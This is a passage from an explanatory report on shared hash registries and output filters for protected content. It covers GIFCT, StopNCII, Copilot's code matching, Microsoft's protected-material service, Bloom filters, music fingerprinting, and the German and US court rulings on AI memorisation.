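Longer codes make such collisions much rarer. Two unrelated PDQ codes differ in about 128 digits on average, and Meta suggests treating codes that differ in 31 or fewer digits as a match. Some edits still defeat the method. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles a hash list of child sexual abuse images, says its hashes, made with Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still match pictures after resizing, cropping or colour changes. That is plausible for modest crops, but a small corner of a photograph has few of the whole picture's broad patterns.

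The threshold also has to suit the length of the list, because the software compares each upload with every entry. If an unrelated picture has a one in 10 billion chance of falling within the threshold of any single entry, its chance of a false match against 2.3 million entries, about the size of GIFCT's database, is roughly one in 4,300. A platform that receives 100 million pictures a day would get about 23,000 false matches daily. With a registry of 100 million images, it would get about a million. A threshold that works well for a short list of extreme material could therefore be far too loose for a general register of copyright works.

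### Companies add entries to GIFCT's database

A member company that finds, say, an Islamic State recruitment video on its service computes the hash and adds it to the database with a label. The company keeps the video, and GIFCT stores neither the file nor any data about the person who posted it. GIFCT's transparency report for 2024 (GIFCT, 2025) lists the grounds for inclusion, which can be a link to a group on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIL, a type of behaviour such as terrorist recruitment, or a particular attack.

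Only member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. GIFCT's *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022) states that governments do not have access. Members use the hashes to look for matching material on their own services, but a match does not trigger any automatic action. Each company applies its own rules, so one might delete a clip that another leaves up as part of a news report.

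Speed matters most when an attacker films the violence. GIFCT can then activate an incident response, in which members exchange information and, in some types of incident, hash the attacker's footage. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports seven activations in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Its *Incident Response* (2026) reports that GIFCT announced a response to a violent extremist event in Kuching, Malaysia, on 21 October 2026 and closed it the next day.

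### Individuals add entries to StopNCII

The hashes in StopNCII come from the people in the pictures. An adult who fears that a former partner will post a nude photograph selects the file on their own phone or computer. Software on the device computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the device. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, the person receives a case number and must keep it with a PIN to check progress, because StopNCII cannot recover lost details. Participating companies receive the hash, look for matches and remove any that break their own policies on intimate images. Companies that join later also receive the existing hashes.

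Because SWGfL never sees the photograph, it can't check whether the image is intimate or whether the person submitting the hash is the one shown. Participating platforms check this later, when they find a match and review it. Submitting the hash of a politician's campaign photograph would therefore achieve little, as long as the platforms do review their matches. By contrast, someone who adds a false entry to Content ID can start collecting advertising money before anybody looks at the entry.

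The design leaves out people who don't have the file. Someone whose former partner holds the only copy of a photograph cannot compute its hash. StopNCII also does not help on sites that have not joined, according to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses with help from a UK nonprofit*. StopNCII's partners include Google, Meta, Microsoft Bing, Reddit, Snap, X, Pornhub and OnlyFans.

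### Entries, copies and matches

GIFCT had 44 member companies in November 2026, up from 33 at the end of 2024, according to GIFCT (2026). Of those 33, 24 had connected to its hash database or were doing so. The database then held about 2.3 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 text documents. Each item had between five and six hashes on average, presumably because differently edited copies produce slightly different codes. StopNCII announced that people were using it to protect 2 million images (UK Safer Internet Centre, *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*).

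These totals give the size of the lists but not the number of copies the platforms found, because each company does its own matching. GIFCT's 2024 figures for the database cover entries, labels and feedback but not matches. The share of copies found also depends on which services take part. GIFCT worked with the UK Home Office on a 2026 study of file-sharing sites, where extreme right-wing groups distribute historic Nazi material. This material remained available despite hash matching, and links posted on other services were especially hard to monitor.

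### Nobody outside can check the entries

The closest available measure of accuracy for GIFCT's database is the feedback members give on one another's entries. By the end of 2024, about 2% of hashes had feedback, and most of it agreed with the entry. This is weak evidence because members choose which entries to comment on, so those entries may not represent the rest. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen entries would be more informative. If reviewers found 20 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be about 2%, give or take one percentage point.

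Such a review needs the original material, since nobody can judge a video from its hash. GIFCT doesn't hold the originals, and members delete theirs when their retention periods end. A member may remove a hash once it no longer has the original file, but it doesn't have to, so the database can contain entries that nobody can check.

At the IWF, human assessors grade every image and video before its hash joins the list. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, they assessed 514,831 items in 2025, more than all the distinct items in GIFCT's database at the end of 2024, so size is not the main obstacle to reviewing GIFCT's items the same way. However, the IWF's assessors have a clearer legal definition to apply. About 91% of GIFCT's hashes carry a behavioural label, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Whether a clip glorifies an attack can depend on its caption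 or the documentary it appears in, which the hash does not record.

In 2024, researchers from START, an American terrorism research consortium, led a working group that reviewed the database. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations on the database's transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT committed to implementing during 2025. GIFCT also says members removed hashes that were no longer needed, which slightly reduced the total.

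### Appeals and the widening rules

Someone whose post is removed after a match may never learn that a shared hash was the reason. Even a successful appeal may restore the post on only one service, because the hash stays in the database unless the company that submitted it takes it out, and other members can still act on it. GIFCT requires members to have an appeals process for users and directs questions about particular content to those members, but its own feedback system is for companies, not users.

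Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) describes a discussion in which participants called for ways to contest wrongful removals and revise disputed entries. They worried most about wrongful enforcement against groups such as Muslims and speakers of minority languages, and about the loss of footage that could serve as evidence. They also credited GIFCT with human rights assessments, outside advisers and regular reporting. One participant thought that refusing to use hash databases would probably carry larger risks than using them, particularly for children.

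They also warned of scope creep, in which a system built for one purpose spreads to others with weaker justification. GIFCT's rules first covered images and videos from groups on the UN list, then added attackers' own footage in 2019, and later manifestos and links. GIFCT (2021) defended the later expansion as a response to harmful material that the old rules missed, and said it had put human rights at the forefront of the process. The original rules covered al-Qaida and ISIL but not the far-right gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, so keeping them unchanged would have preserved a bias.

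Opening the database to everyone would make errors easier to find, but it would let propagandists test edited videos until one escaped detection. Anyone with a particular picture could also find out whether it was listed. When the consultancy BSR assessed Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share child-safety signals, it warned that disclosure could help people manipulate the system and could attract government pressure for user data. It suggested sharing more information with a select group than with the public. Under a similar arrangement, outside researchers could check a sample of GIFCT's entries if members kept the originals long enough.

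### How much control the largest members have

Until 2026, only founding companies sat on GIFCT's board. Microsoft chaired it in 2024, YouTube in 2025 and Meta in 2026. A human rights assessment recommended in 2021 that GIFCT widen the board, and members elected Discord and Twitch to it in late 2025 (GIFCT, *2025*, 2025). GIFCT has since opened another elected seat. Once that seat is filled, elected companies will hold as many seats as founders if Meta, Microsoft and YouTube remain the only founders on the board. Civil society and government representatives advise the board but don't vote on it.

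Large companies influence GIFCT's database by deciding which material belongs in it and by submitting hashes, but they can't earn money from a match as they can through Content ID. GIFCT doesn't break down its published totals by contributor, so outsiders can't tell whether a few companies supplied most of the hashes. GIFCT's answer to concerns about this influence is that each member decides for itself what to do after a match. That protects a platform with enough moderators to review the matches, but a small one may delete everything that matches and so adopt a larger company's judgement.

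StopNCII also depends on Meta, which contributed to its technology and launch and still provides money and technical support, according to *Supporters*. But the people who submit their images, not Meta, choose what goes on the list, so there is less room for capture.

### AI generators

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, and GIFCT's *Membership* also lists Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which offer AI image tools. Membership doesn't show that a company screens its models' outputs. GIFCT described the members connected to its database at the end of 2024 as mainly concerned with material from users, and it doesn't list output screening among the benefits of joining. StopNCII describes checks on images that people upload or that platforms already hold. When Google joined StopNCII, its product manager Griffin Hunt cited "the scale of the open web", which suggests search rather than image generation.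 It is therefore unclear whether any image or video generator checks its outputs against either list.

Such a check would catch little, because a newly generated picture usually won't match any listed code, even if it shows a real person naked or praises a real attack. A match is more likely if the model has memorised a widely reposted image, or if a user uploads a listed picture and asks for a small change. The company could stop the second kind of request earlier by checking the upload. Checking uploads would not stop someone from using an ordinary clothed photograph to make a fake nude, because StopNCII accepts only pictures that are nude, semi-nude or sexual.

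Hash lists could help more once a fake exists. SWGfL wants platforms to share hashes of intimate images that one of them has verified, including synthetic ones, so that the others can block copies. An AI company that confirmed a complaint about a fake made with its own tool could also add the image's hash, so that other platforms could block copies.

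## Filters that check AI-written code and text

A shared hash list helps platforms find files that users have already posted. A company that runs an AI model can act earlier, by comparing each output with existing works before the user receives it. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, does this for Copilot, its AI programming assistant. Microsoft sells similar checks to other developers. Both companies choose which works to index, so authors don't have to register anything but have little say in whether the filters cover their work.

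### Copilot and public code

Anyone can read the code in a public GitHub repository, but its authors still own it. Many publish it under a licence that allows reuse on conditions, such as crediting the author. A programmer who accepts a copied function from Copilot without knowing where it came from can easily break those conditions.

In June 2022 GitHub let users block any suggestion of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Later that year GitHub acknowledged in *Preview* that blocking did not suit every use, so it added the option of seeing the source instead. Copilot now compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. Depending on the settings, it discards a matching suggestion or shows it with links to files containing the same code and the name of any licence it found.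 GitHub says the search covers billions of files and has to finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds, which leaves no time for a person to look at the match.

A match shows that the same code exists elsewhere, but not who wrote it first. GitHub's example is a line that starts a web page built with React, a popular programming library. The line appears word for word in thousands of files, under many licences, because it is the conventional way to do the job. It has only about 65 characters, but a few such lines in a row would reach 150. A programmer who followed the links would find many people who had used the code, but might not find its author.

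GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions. For a programmer who accepts 200 suggestions a day, 1% would still mean two matches a day. The figure doesn't measure how often Copilot copies code, because it includes conventional code that nobody could reasonably claim and leaves out copied code that differs slightly from the original.

Copilot does not look for matches to code that the programmer wrote or to suggestions that the programmer has changed. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it may lack recent projects. Some of its links lead to code that the owner has since moved or deleted.

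Copilot notifies only the programmer when its output matches existing code, and the programmer decides whether to credit the author or remove the code. The Trademark Clearinghouse, by contrast, notifies the owner of a mark when someone registers a matching domain name despite a warning. The programmer may miss matches from Copilot's cloud agent, which carries out whole programming tasks by itself, because the agent records them in a session log that the programmer has to open.

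GitHub promises to protect its business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's suggestions if they block matching code. It later extended the promise to Business and Enterprise customers who allow matches, if they comply with the licences Copilot shows them. This indirectly benefits code authors, because companies must respect their terms to keep the protection.

### Microsoft's list of protected material

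Microsoft's service, part of Azure AI Content Safety, lets any developer submit a model's output to check it for known protected material. Microsoft sets a different threshold for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | What the service should flag |
|---|---|
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words, or a substantial part of the song |
| News | More than 200 characters copied from an article or substantially similar to part of one |
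| Recipes | 40 or more characters of matching anecdote, creative naming or creative description |
| "Selected web content" | More than 200 characters from webmd.com |
| Code | Matches to GitHub repositories indexed up to 6 April 2023 |

Two hundred characters is about 35 English words, so the service lets a developer quote roughly three times as much from a newspaper as from a song. The lower limit for songs is sensible because a chorus may have only 20 words. The recipe rule also follows copyright law fairly closely, leaving lists of ingredients and basic cooking instructions free for anyone to use.

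The choice of works is harder to justify. "Selected web content" covers only one website, the health publisher WebMD. The service should flag a chatbot's copy of a WebMD page of medical advice, but the web category does not cover a similar page from a hospital or a patients' charity. Microsoft's guide gives no reason for the choice.

None of the four text categories covers books or academic papers. Yet the guide suggests that a marketing agency could use the service to avoid publishing excerpts from books, and that an e-learning company could use it to keep textbooks and academic papers out of its lessons. A customer who relied on those suggestions could copy a page of a novel and take the lack of a flag as clearance.

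When GitHub announced that it was offering its code search through Azure, it said it wanted everyone to have the capability, whichever tool they used. But the index available to other developers stops in April 2023, while Copilot's own is at most a few months old. Copilot can therefore recognise a library published in 2024, but a rival assistant that relies on Azure cannot.

Microsoft's guide describes no way for a rightsholder to add a work to the service, check whether it is covered, or object if it is missing. YouTube turns most musicians away from Content ID, but it at least publishes the conditions for getting in. Microsoft's guide also gives no recall or precision figures, so a customer can't tell how much copying the service misses, even within its five categories. Still, a filter for some works is better than none, and Microsoft has no general duty to offer one. Each new category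 costs money to build and maintain.

### Word runs and Bloom filters

Filters of this kind usually compare word or character sequences, using an index of overlapping runs from the protected texts. If several consecutive runs match, the software joins them into one longer quotation:

length of quotation = length of one run + number of consecutive matches − 1

Suppose a protected story contains the sentence "The lighthouse keeper counted nine ships before the fog came in". Its eleven words contain seven runs of five consecutive words. The table shows what a filter that ignores capitalization would find in five AI outputs.

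| Output | Matching runs | Longest quotation found |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | 7 | 11 words |
| "The lighthouse keeper counted nine ships before the mist arrived" | 4 | 8 words |
| "The lighthouse keeper counted several ships before the fog came in" | 2 | 6 words |
| "Nine vessels had passed when mist hid the sea from the man in the tower" | 0 | None |
| "Le gardien du phare compta neuf navires avant l'arrivée du brouillard" | 0 | None |

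A threshold of eight words would flag the first two outputs. Lowering it to six would also catch the third, but many sentences that were not copied share six consecutive words with something in a large collection of books. No threshold would catch the paraphrase or the French translation, because neither shares a five-word run with the original, even though a reader would recognise the scene.

The length of the runs matters as much as the threshold. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes a filter that rejects a text if any of its runs is on the list, and notes that shorter runs make the filter stricter because it then rejects texts over smaller partial matches.

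A plain list of every five-word run in 10,000 books of 100,000 words each would hold about a billion runs and take up roughly 30 gigabytes. A Bloom filter is a compact substitute. It starts as a long row of zeros. For each protected run, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the software changes the digits there to 1. To check a new run, the software looks at the positions the same functions pick for it. If any of them holds a 0, the run is definitely not in the index. If they all hold a 1, it probably is, although other runs may have set those digits by coincidence.

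With ten bits for each run and seven hash functions, the billion runs fit into 1.25 gigabytes, and about 0.8% of unlisted runs produce a false match. Requiring several matches in a row removes most of these errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that four consecutive unlisted runs match falsely is about one in 200 million.

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes BloomScrub, a system that works this way with runs of 25 characters. A Bloom filter never misses a run that was added to it, so BloomScrub finds every exact quotation of 25 characters or more from the works in its index. It also joins short overlapping quotations, which helps with text stitched together from several copied pieces. But even the phrase "in the middle of the night" has 26 characters, so somebody still has to decide how long a quotation must be before it matters.

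The guarantee also covers only exact copies of passages in the index. A Bloom filter can show a company that a passage is protected, but to stay compact it does not record which book the passage came from or who owns it, so Copilot could not show its links using a Bloom filter alone. An operator cannot simply delete a work from an ordinary Bloom filter when its copyright expires or someone successfully disputes the entry, because clearing the work's digits might erase other works. The operator would have to rebuild the filter.

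### Paraphrases and summaries

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) argues that EU copyright law can treat similarity in narrative structure, character development and the arrangement of creative elements as infringement, while technical checks on AI models focus on literal copying. Copyright does not protect style alone, so a better filter would have to distinguish a borrowed plot from a borrowed writing style.

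Embeddings can find paraphrases, but they are less reliable for deciding which ones might infringe copyright. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of methods for preventing copyright infringement by language models, reports that similarity scores from a small embedding model could not distinguish a harmless summary from a detailed paraphrase of a plot. A two-line description of a novel and a scene-by-scene retelling can both score highly because they are about the same characters and events, although the description is usually lawful and the retelling may not be.

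CopyShield's evaluation therefore relied on human raters for this part of the benchmark. Two language-technology researchers and a law student each rated 50 outputs from each of five methods, for 750 ratings in all. They scored each output's plot detail, closeness to the source and coherence, and flagged any that might infringe. This design is reasonable for comparing methods, but 50 outputs per method is a small sample, and a law student's flag does not show that a court would find infringement.

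The ratings also showed a drawback of building the protection into the model instead of checking its output. One method, direct preference optimisation, trained the model to prefer some answers over others. An AI judge rated this model's answers as no better than those of the unprotected model, but gave it partial credit for staying on the subject. On questions about the content of stories, human raters gave its coherence 2.0 out of 5, the lowest score of any method. It got stuck in repetitive paraphrase on 55% of those questions. The AI judge's ratings alone would not have shown how badly the training had damaged the model.

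Another approach is to check the model's internal states for signs that it is about to reproduce protected text. *ISACL* (2025) tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and found paraphrased copying harder to detect than literal copying. The real gap may be larger than the test suggests, because the paraphrase detector was trained only on the 30% of examples that overlapped most with the source text and the 30% that overlapped least. The training left out the middle 40%, which a reviewer would also find hardest to judge.

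*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* found that removing protected passages from a model's training data does not always stop the model from completing them word for word. Near-duplicates of a passage may remain in the data, or the text may follow a predictable pattern. An output filter would still catch such a completion, but the match would not show that the model had copied the registered text.

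Filters also fail on exact copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers have recovered long, nearly verbatim passages of copyrighted books from deployed commercial models. Safeguards against this vary widely between companies.

The people in those experiments were trying to obtain the text. Few researchers have studied how often ordinary users receive copied passages without asking for them, and judging any filter requires knowing that rate. In the earlier example, where one output in a thousand contained a copy, about half of the flags were correct. If only one in 100,000 did, about 99% of the same filter's flags would be wrong.

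### Publishers who pool their articles

Academic publishers have shared a text-matching service since 2008. Crossref, a membership organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly works, gives its members access to iThenticate, Turnitin's text-comparison software. An editor uploads a new manuscript and receives a similarity score and a report that highlights any matching passages. According to Crossref's *Similarity Check*, the comparison database holds more than 78 million full-text scholarly items, as well as general web content.

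Publishers supply those texts to use the service. To join, a publisher must let Turnitin index its whole catalogue and include working full-text links in at least 90% of its Crossref article records. In return, it gets cheaper checks and the assurance that other publishers' editors will see any overlap with its own articles. The annual fee is 20% of the publisher's Crossref membership fee, plus a charge for each document after the first hundred. Small journals therefore pay less than large publishers, but individual authors can't join.

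This arrangement gives Crossref a published estimate of coverage, which most registries lack. In 2017 the database held 60 million of the 88 million works registered with Crossref, or 68%, according to Crossref's *Now put your hands up for a Similarity Check update*. Even a perfect matcher would have missed copies of the rest. Both the database and the number of registered works have grown since, so the share could now be higher or lower.

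The editor makes the decision because the score would also rise if two papers described the same laboratory procedure in nearly identical words, or if one quoted the other at length with proper credit. The editor can open the matching article, read both passages and ask the author for an explanation. Microsoft's service applies the same character threshold to every news article and has no such review step.

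Crossref's members checked over four million manuscripts in 2016, about 11,000 a day, and editors at each publisher could read the reports on its submissions. A popular chatbot produces far more text, and its users expect an answer within seconds. An AI company could afford to have people review only a small sample of outputs, or the matches that somebody complains about.

The incentive to contribute would also differ. In Crossref's service, the publishers who supply texts benefit from the checks. With AI, the companies that needed the checks would mostly not own the works, and the authors who supplied them would get no discount on anything they use. Authors might still take part to keep their work out of AI outputs, but they would have more reason to ask for payment or for limits on how else AI companies could use their texts.

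### Anthropic's filter in court

A filter can matter in court even if nobody has measured how well it works. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for copying their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in June by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, held that training the models on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims based on a list of works.

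For the purposes of the ruling, the court accepted the authors' argument that the models had memorised their books and could have recited them almost word for word. This did not defeat Anthropic's defence, because software between users and the models filtered what users typed and what the models returned. The authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. The court compared the filtering to Google Books' limits on how many snippets of a book one person can see, which stop people from using the search tool to read the book free.

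American courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use of copyrighted work is fair. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the court counted the fact that no infringing outputs reached the public in Anthropic's favour on two of them, the amount of the books it had used and the harm to their market. The court also mentioned this when assessing a third factor, the purpose of the copying.

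The ruling is nevertheless weak evidence that the filter worked. The authors brought no claim about outputs, so neither side had to test it, and the court wrote that infringing outputs would have made "a different case". A company whose filter had visibly failed could not rely on the ruling in the same way as a company whose filter nobody has challenged.

The court also left open whether Anthropic could lawfully copy books for its filter, which neither side had asked it to decide. The question affects every service described here, because an index of protected texts has to be made from copies of them. This is not a problem for Crossref, because its publishers agree to the indexing. Someone who indexed novels without asking the novelists would have to argue that copying a book to prevent its reproduction is itself fair use. That argument seems strong, but the court did not rule on it.

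### Nine German song lyrics

The Munich Regional Court took a stricter view of memorisation. GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled that both memorising the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*.

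Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, but OpenAI denied that the model contained copies of them. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to very simple questions, and the court thought they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters. GEMA did not have to identify which parameters held each song.

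The court also refused to apply the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them and which GEMA had opted out of. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court thought the exception so clearly inapplicable that it saw no need to consult the Court of Justice of the European Union. It noted that the Court of Justice would clarify the law in the Hungarian publisher's case against Google. That may not happen, because the Advocate General in that case has since treated the questions about training as hypothetical.

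GEMA won on its main copyright claims, but the judgment is not final and the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The Regional Court has meanwhile reached a similar conclusion about the AI music generator Suno, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

If the appeal court agrees, a filter would solve only part of an AI company's legal problem in Germany. A lyrics filter with Microsoft's limit of 11 words might have stopped ChatGPT from infringing copyright by printing the nine songs, but OpenAI would still have been liable for the copies in the model.

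But without the outputs, GEMA would have had difficulty proving that those copies existed. Outsiders can't read a song from a model's internal numbers, so they have to infer from its answers what it has memorised. A good filter therefore protects songwriters from unauthorised copies but also hides the evidence that the model can produce them. The company could keep that evidence by logging which protected works its filter blocked and how often. A regulator or court would learn more from this log than from the filtered answers.

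### When a model contains a copy

Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, expect American courts to ask how easily someone can get a work out of a model. The model probably contains a copy in the legal sense if this is easy, but probably doesn't if it takes thousands of attempts, because the model would then be producing the text on the spot as one of many possible answers. They compare the second case to Microsoft Word, which contains every letter needed to write *Hamlet* but does not contain the play.

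Whether a model contains a copy of a book in the legal sense can differ from one book to the next. Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, with a 99.2% match to the original text. In similar tests, it produced nothing close to Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained on that book too. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the model probably contains a copy of the first book but not the second.

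A company can't easily list the works its model has memorised. One research project involving Cooper and Lemley used more than a year of GPU time to test roughly 200 books, about 0.1% of the books in a single training collection. A filter that covered only books known to be memorised would therefore leave most of the risk unexamined, so a company that wants to catch copied books has to compare outputs with a much wider index.

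*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that recovering a text from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy of it. The main disagreement is over how much the researcher's prompts contribute to the result. Lemley and Cooper answer that careful tests rule out the prompts as the source. They cite measurements on passages from books too recent for the models to have seen. The models had at most about one chance in ten million billion of reproducing these passages, while passages that count as memorised can be many billions of times likelier to be reproduced. This is convincing evidence that the model retains the text, but it doesn't settle whether the law should call the result a copy.

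Lemley and Cooper connect filters to a copyright doctrine called *de minimis*, under which courts ignore trivial copying. If a company's safeguards make a memorised book very hard to obtain, a court might treat the copy inside the model as too inaccessible to matter. Lemley and Cooper admit that this would extend existing law, and they cite a study which found that the *de minimis* argument usually fails. Lemley has represented Anthropic, Meta and Stability AI in copyright cases, although he had no clients in July 2026. The argument would favour such companies, but Lemley and Cooper also conclude, against those companies' interests, that some models probably contain infringing copies unless a defence such as fair use applies.

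An English court rejected the idea that a model is a copy in the picture agency Getty Images' case over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court considered a different kind of model and different evidence from the Munich court, so the two rulings don't contradict each other on the facts, but they leave AI companies uncertain whether a filter is enough.

The difference matters most for models that anyone can download. Lemley and Cooper point out that if such a model contains a copy of a book, every download makes another copy. The person who downloads it can also run it without any filter. OpenAI or Anthropic can check every answer that passes through its own service, but Meta cannot check the answers of a Llama model running on somebody else's computer.

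## Fingerprint checks on AI-generated music

Music generators such as Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria run as online services, so their operators can check every track, and they can buy this checking from a specialist. Audible Magic, a Californian company, has sold audio matching to social networks, record labels and film studios for more than 25 years. At least three AI music services use it, making it the closest thing AI companies have to a shared lookup service. Two of the three use it to check user inputs rather than the model's output.

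### What the generators check

In April 2025 Udio agreed to fingerprint every track as its model generates it and to register the fingerprint with Audible Magic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management* (2025). A streaming service that later receives the track can look it up, learn that it came from Udio and apply its own rules for such music. The same technology can compare a new track with the commercial recordings in Audible Magic's database. But the companies presented the deal mainly as a way to label Udio's music for others, and did not explain what Udio would do with a track that matched one of those recordings.

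Suno uses Audible Magic at the start of the process to check recordings that users upload for the AI to build songs from, as described in Suno's *Ensuring Content Integrity*. Suno also screens users' lyrics with help from the lyrics company Musixmatch and replaces artists' names in requests with descriptions of the music, according to its *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*. Stable Audio 2.0, another music generator, also checks uploads with Audible Magic.

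Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works* explains that rightsholders often tolerate their music in ordinary user videos but want AI services to block it by default. However, a musician who uploads her own released song produces the same match as a stranger who uploads it. Upload checks also can't catch songs the model memorised in training, because nobody uploads them.

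Google's *A new way to express yourself* (2026), which introduced Lyria 3, says that filters compare the model's outputs with existing content. Google admits that its approach "might not be foolproof" and asks people to report tracks that may violate their rights. Google did not say which works the filters cover, how close a match has to be, or whether the filters use the reference files in Content ID, which another part of the company runs. The later Lyria 3.5 also refuses requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics, according to The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (2026).

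### How peaks become a fingerprint

The song-recognition app Shazam popularized encoding pairs of peaks, the loudest points in a recording. A pair is far more distinctive than a single peak. If each of its three numbers (the two frequencies and the time between them) takes 10 bits, there are about a billion possible codes. The software stores each code with the recording's name and when the pair occurs in it.

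To check a new track, the software computes its codes and looks them up. Some codes will match by coincidence, and the software uses timing to rule those out.

| Shared code | Time in the new track | Time in the registered recording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 s | 47.0 s | 45.0 s |
| B | 3.1 s | 48.1 s | 45.0 s |
| C | 4.6 s | 49.6 s | 45.0 s |
| D | 5.0 s | 12.3 s | 7.3 s |

Codes A, B and C all fit a copy that starts 45 seconds into the registered recording, while D probably matches by chance. The match score is the number of codes with the same time difference between the registered recording and the AI output.

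Changing a recording's speed defeats the simplest fingerprints, which store the frequencies of two peaks and the time between them. If someone plays a recording 20% faster, peaks at 440 and 660 hertz, half a second apart, move to 528 and 792 hertz, about 0.42 seconds apart, and none of the three numbers matches. The ratio between the frequencies is still 1.5, so a design that stores ratios can recover the pair. Audible Magic reports that a significant number of the altered recordings it sees differ in speed by 20% or more, and that about four times as many of these are sped up as slowed down.

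### A new recording of an old tune

An AI version of an existing song usually doesn't match the original's fingerprint when the fingerprint is based on spectral peaks, and neither does a human cover. A singer holding a note at 440 hertz also produces sound at 880, 1,320 and higher multiples. The voice and the vowel determine which of these frequencies is loudest, so a new voice produces different peaks even on the same melody.

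Lyrics need a separate check. Software can transcribe the singing and look for runs of words that match protected lyrics, as the text filters do, although each misheard word breaks a run. A cloned voice singing a new song may not copy any existing song or recording. To detect the clone, a service would need to compare the vocals with samples of the singer's voice, and the singer's complaint would rest on rights in her voice rather than copyright in a song.

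One way to match melodies is to record the steps between notes, in semitones. The tune C–A–G–F–C becomes +9, −2, −2, −5, and keeps those numbers in any key. If a generator flattens the A, the steps become +8, −1, −2, −5. That one change alters two of the four steps, although many listeners would still recognise the tune. A useful matcher therefore has to accept approximate matches, and their number grows quickly as the registry grows.

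Even exact matches can be coincidences. If each step could take ten equally likely values, there would be 100 million possible eight-step phrases. The MLC's database lists about 54 million compositions. If each had 200 steps, they would contain about 10.8 billion phrases, so any given eight-step phrase would appear about 108 times by chance. A given twelve-step phrase would have only about a 1% chance of appearing. Real tunes tend to use small steps and familiar patterns, so coincidences would be more common than this.

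### Learned matching

Engineers can use embeddings instead of writing rules about steps. A network trained on pairs of recordings of the same song can learn that key, tempo and singer matter little. In 2025, machine-learning and speech conferences accepted three Sony AI papers by Joan Serrà and his collaborators on music attribution, recognition and protection. The research is meant to help rightsholders learn when their work appears in generated music.

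Researchers usually test version matching by mixing several known versions of a song into a large collection and scoring how near the top the network ranks them. This is a fair way to compare two networks but a poor guide to output screening, because the collection always contains a right answer. Most AI tracks presumably copy nothing in particular, yet some song will still rank first for each of them. Screening therefore depends on the gap between the scores of true matches and the scores of the songs closest to original tracks. A network could rank the true source first for 90 of 100 cover versions and still be useless as a filter if it gave equally high scores to the closest matches for 100 original songs.

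Human covers also differ from AI output in that a band usually plays the whole song, while a generator might reproduce the chorus and invent the verses. A better test would have listeners mark the generated tracks that copy a known song, then count how many of those the matcher finds and how many other tracks it flags. GEMA's lawsuit against Suno produced roughly this kind of material.

### 338 requests to Suno

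GEMA sued Suno in January 2025 over six songs, among them "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Its staff and lawyers gave Suno's versions 3.5 and 4 the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. They submitted 176 requests for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for each of the others, according to the Munich Regional Court's written judgment, LG München I (2026). Suno returns two recordings per request, so the 338 requests should have produced 676. GEMA said it had picked the most blatant example for each song.

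The court played the originals and the chosen outputs aloud at a hearing in March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the judges refused Suno's requests for an expert and compared the music themselves. They examined details such as bass figures and a minor sixth where the original has a major sixth, and held that these changes did not stop a listener from recognising the songs. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* (2026) calls the outputs "indistinguishable" from the originals, a stronger claim than the judges made. A recording fingerprint would probably have missed all six outputs because they were new performances, but a melody matcher that tolerates small changes might have caught them.

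On 31 July 2026 the court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in a model on German servers, offering that model in Germany and producing recognisable versions of the songs. Each further breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, which the court has yet to set, as DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) reports.

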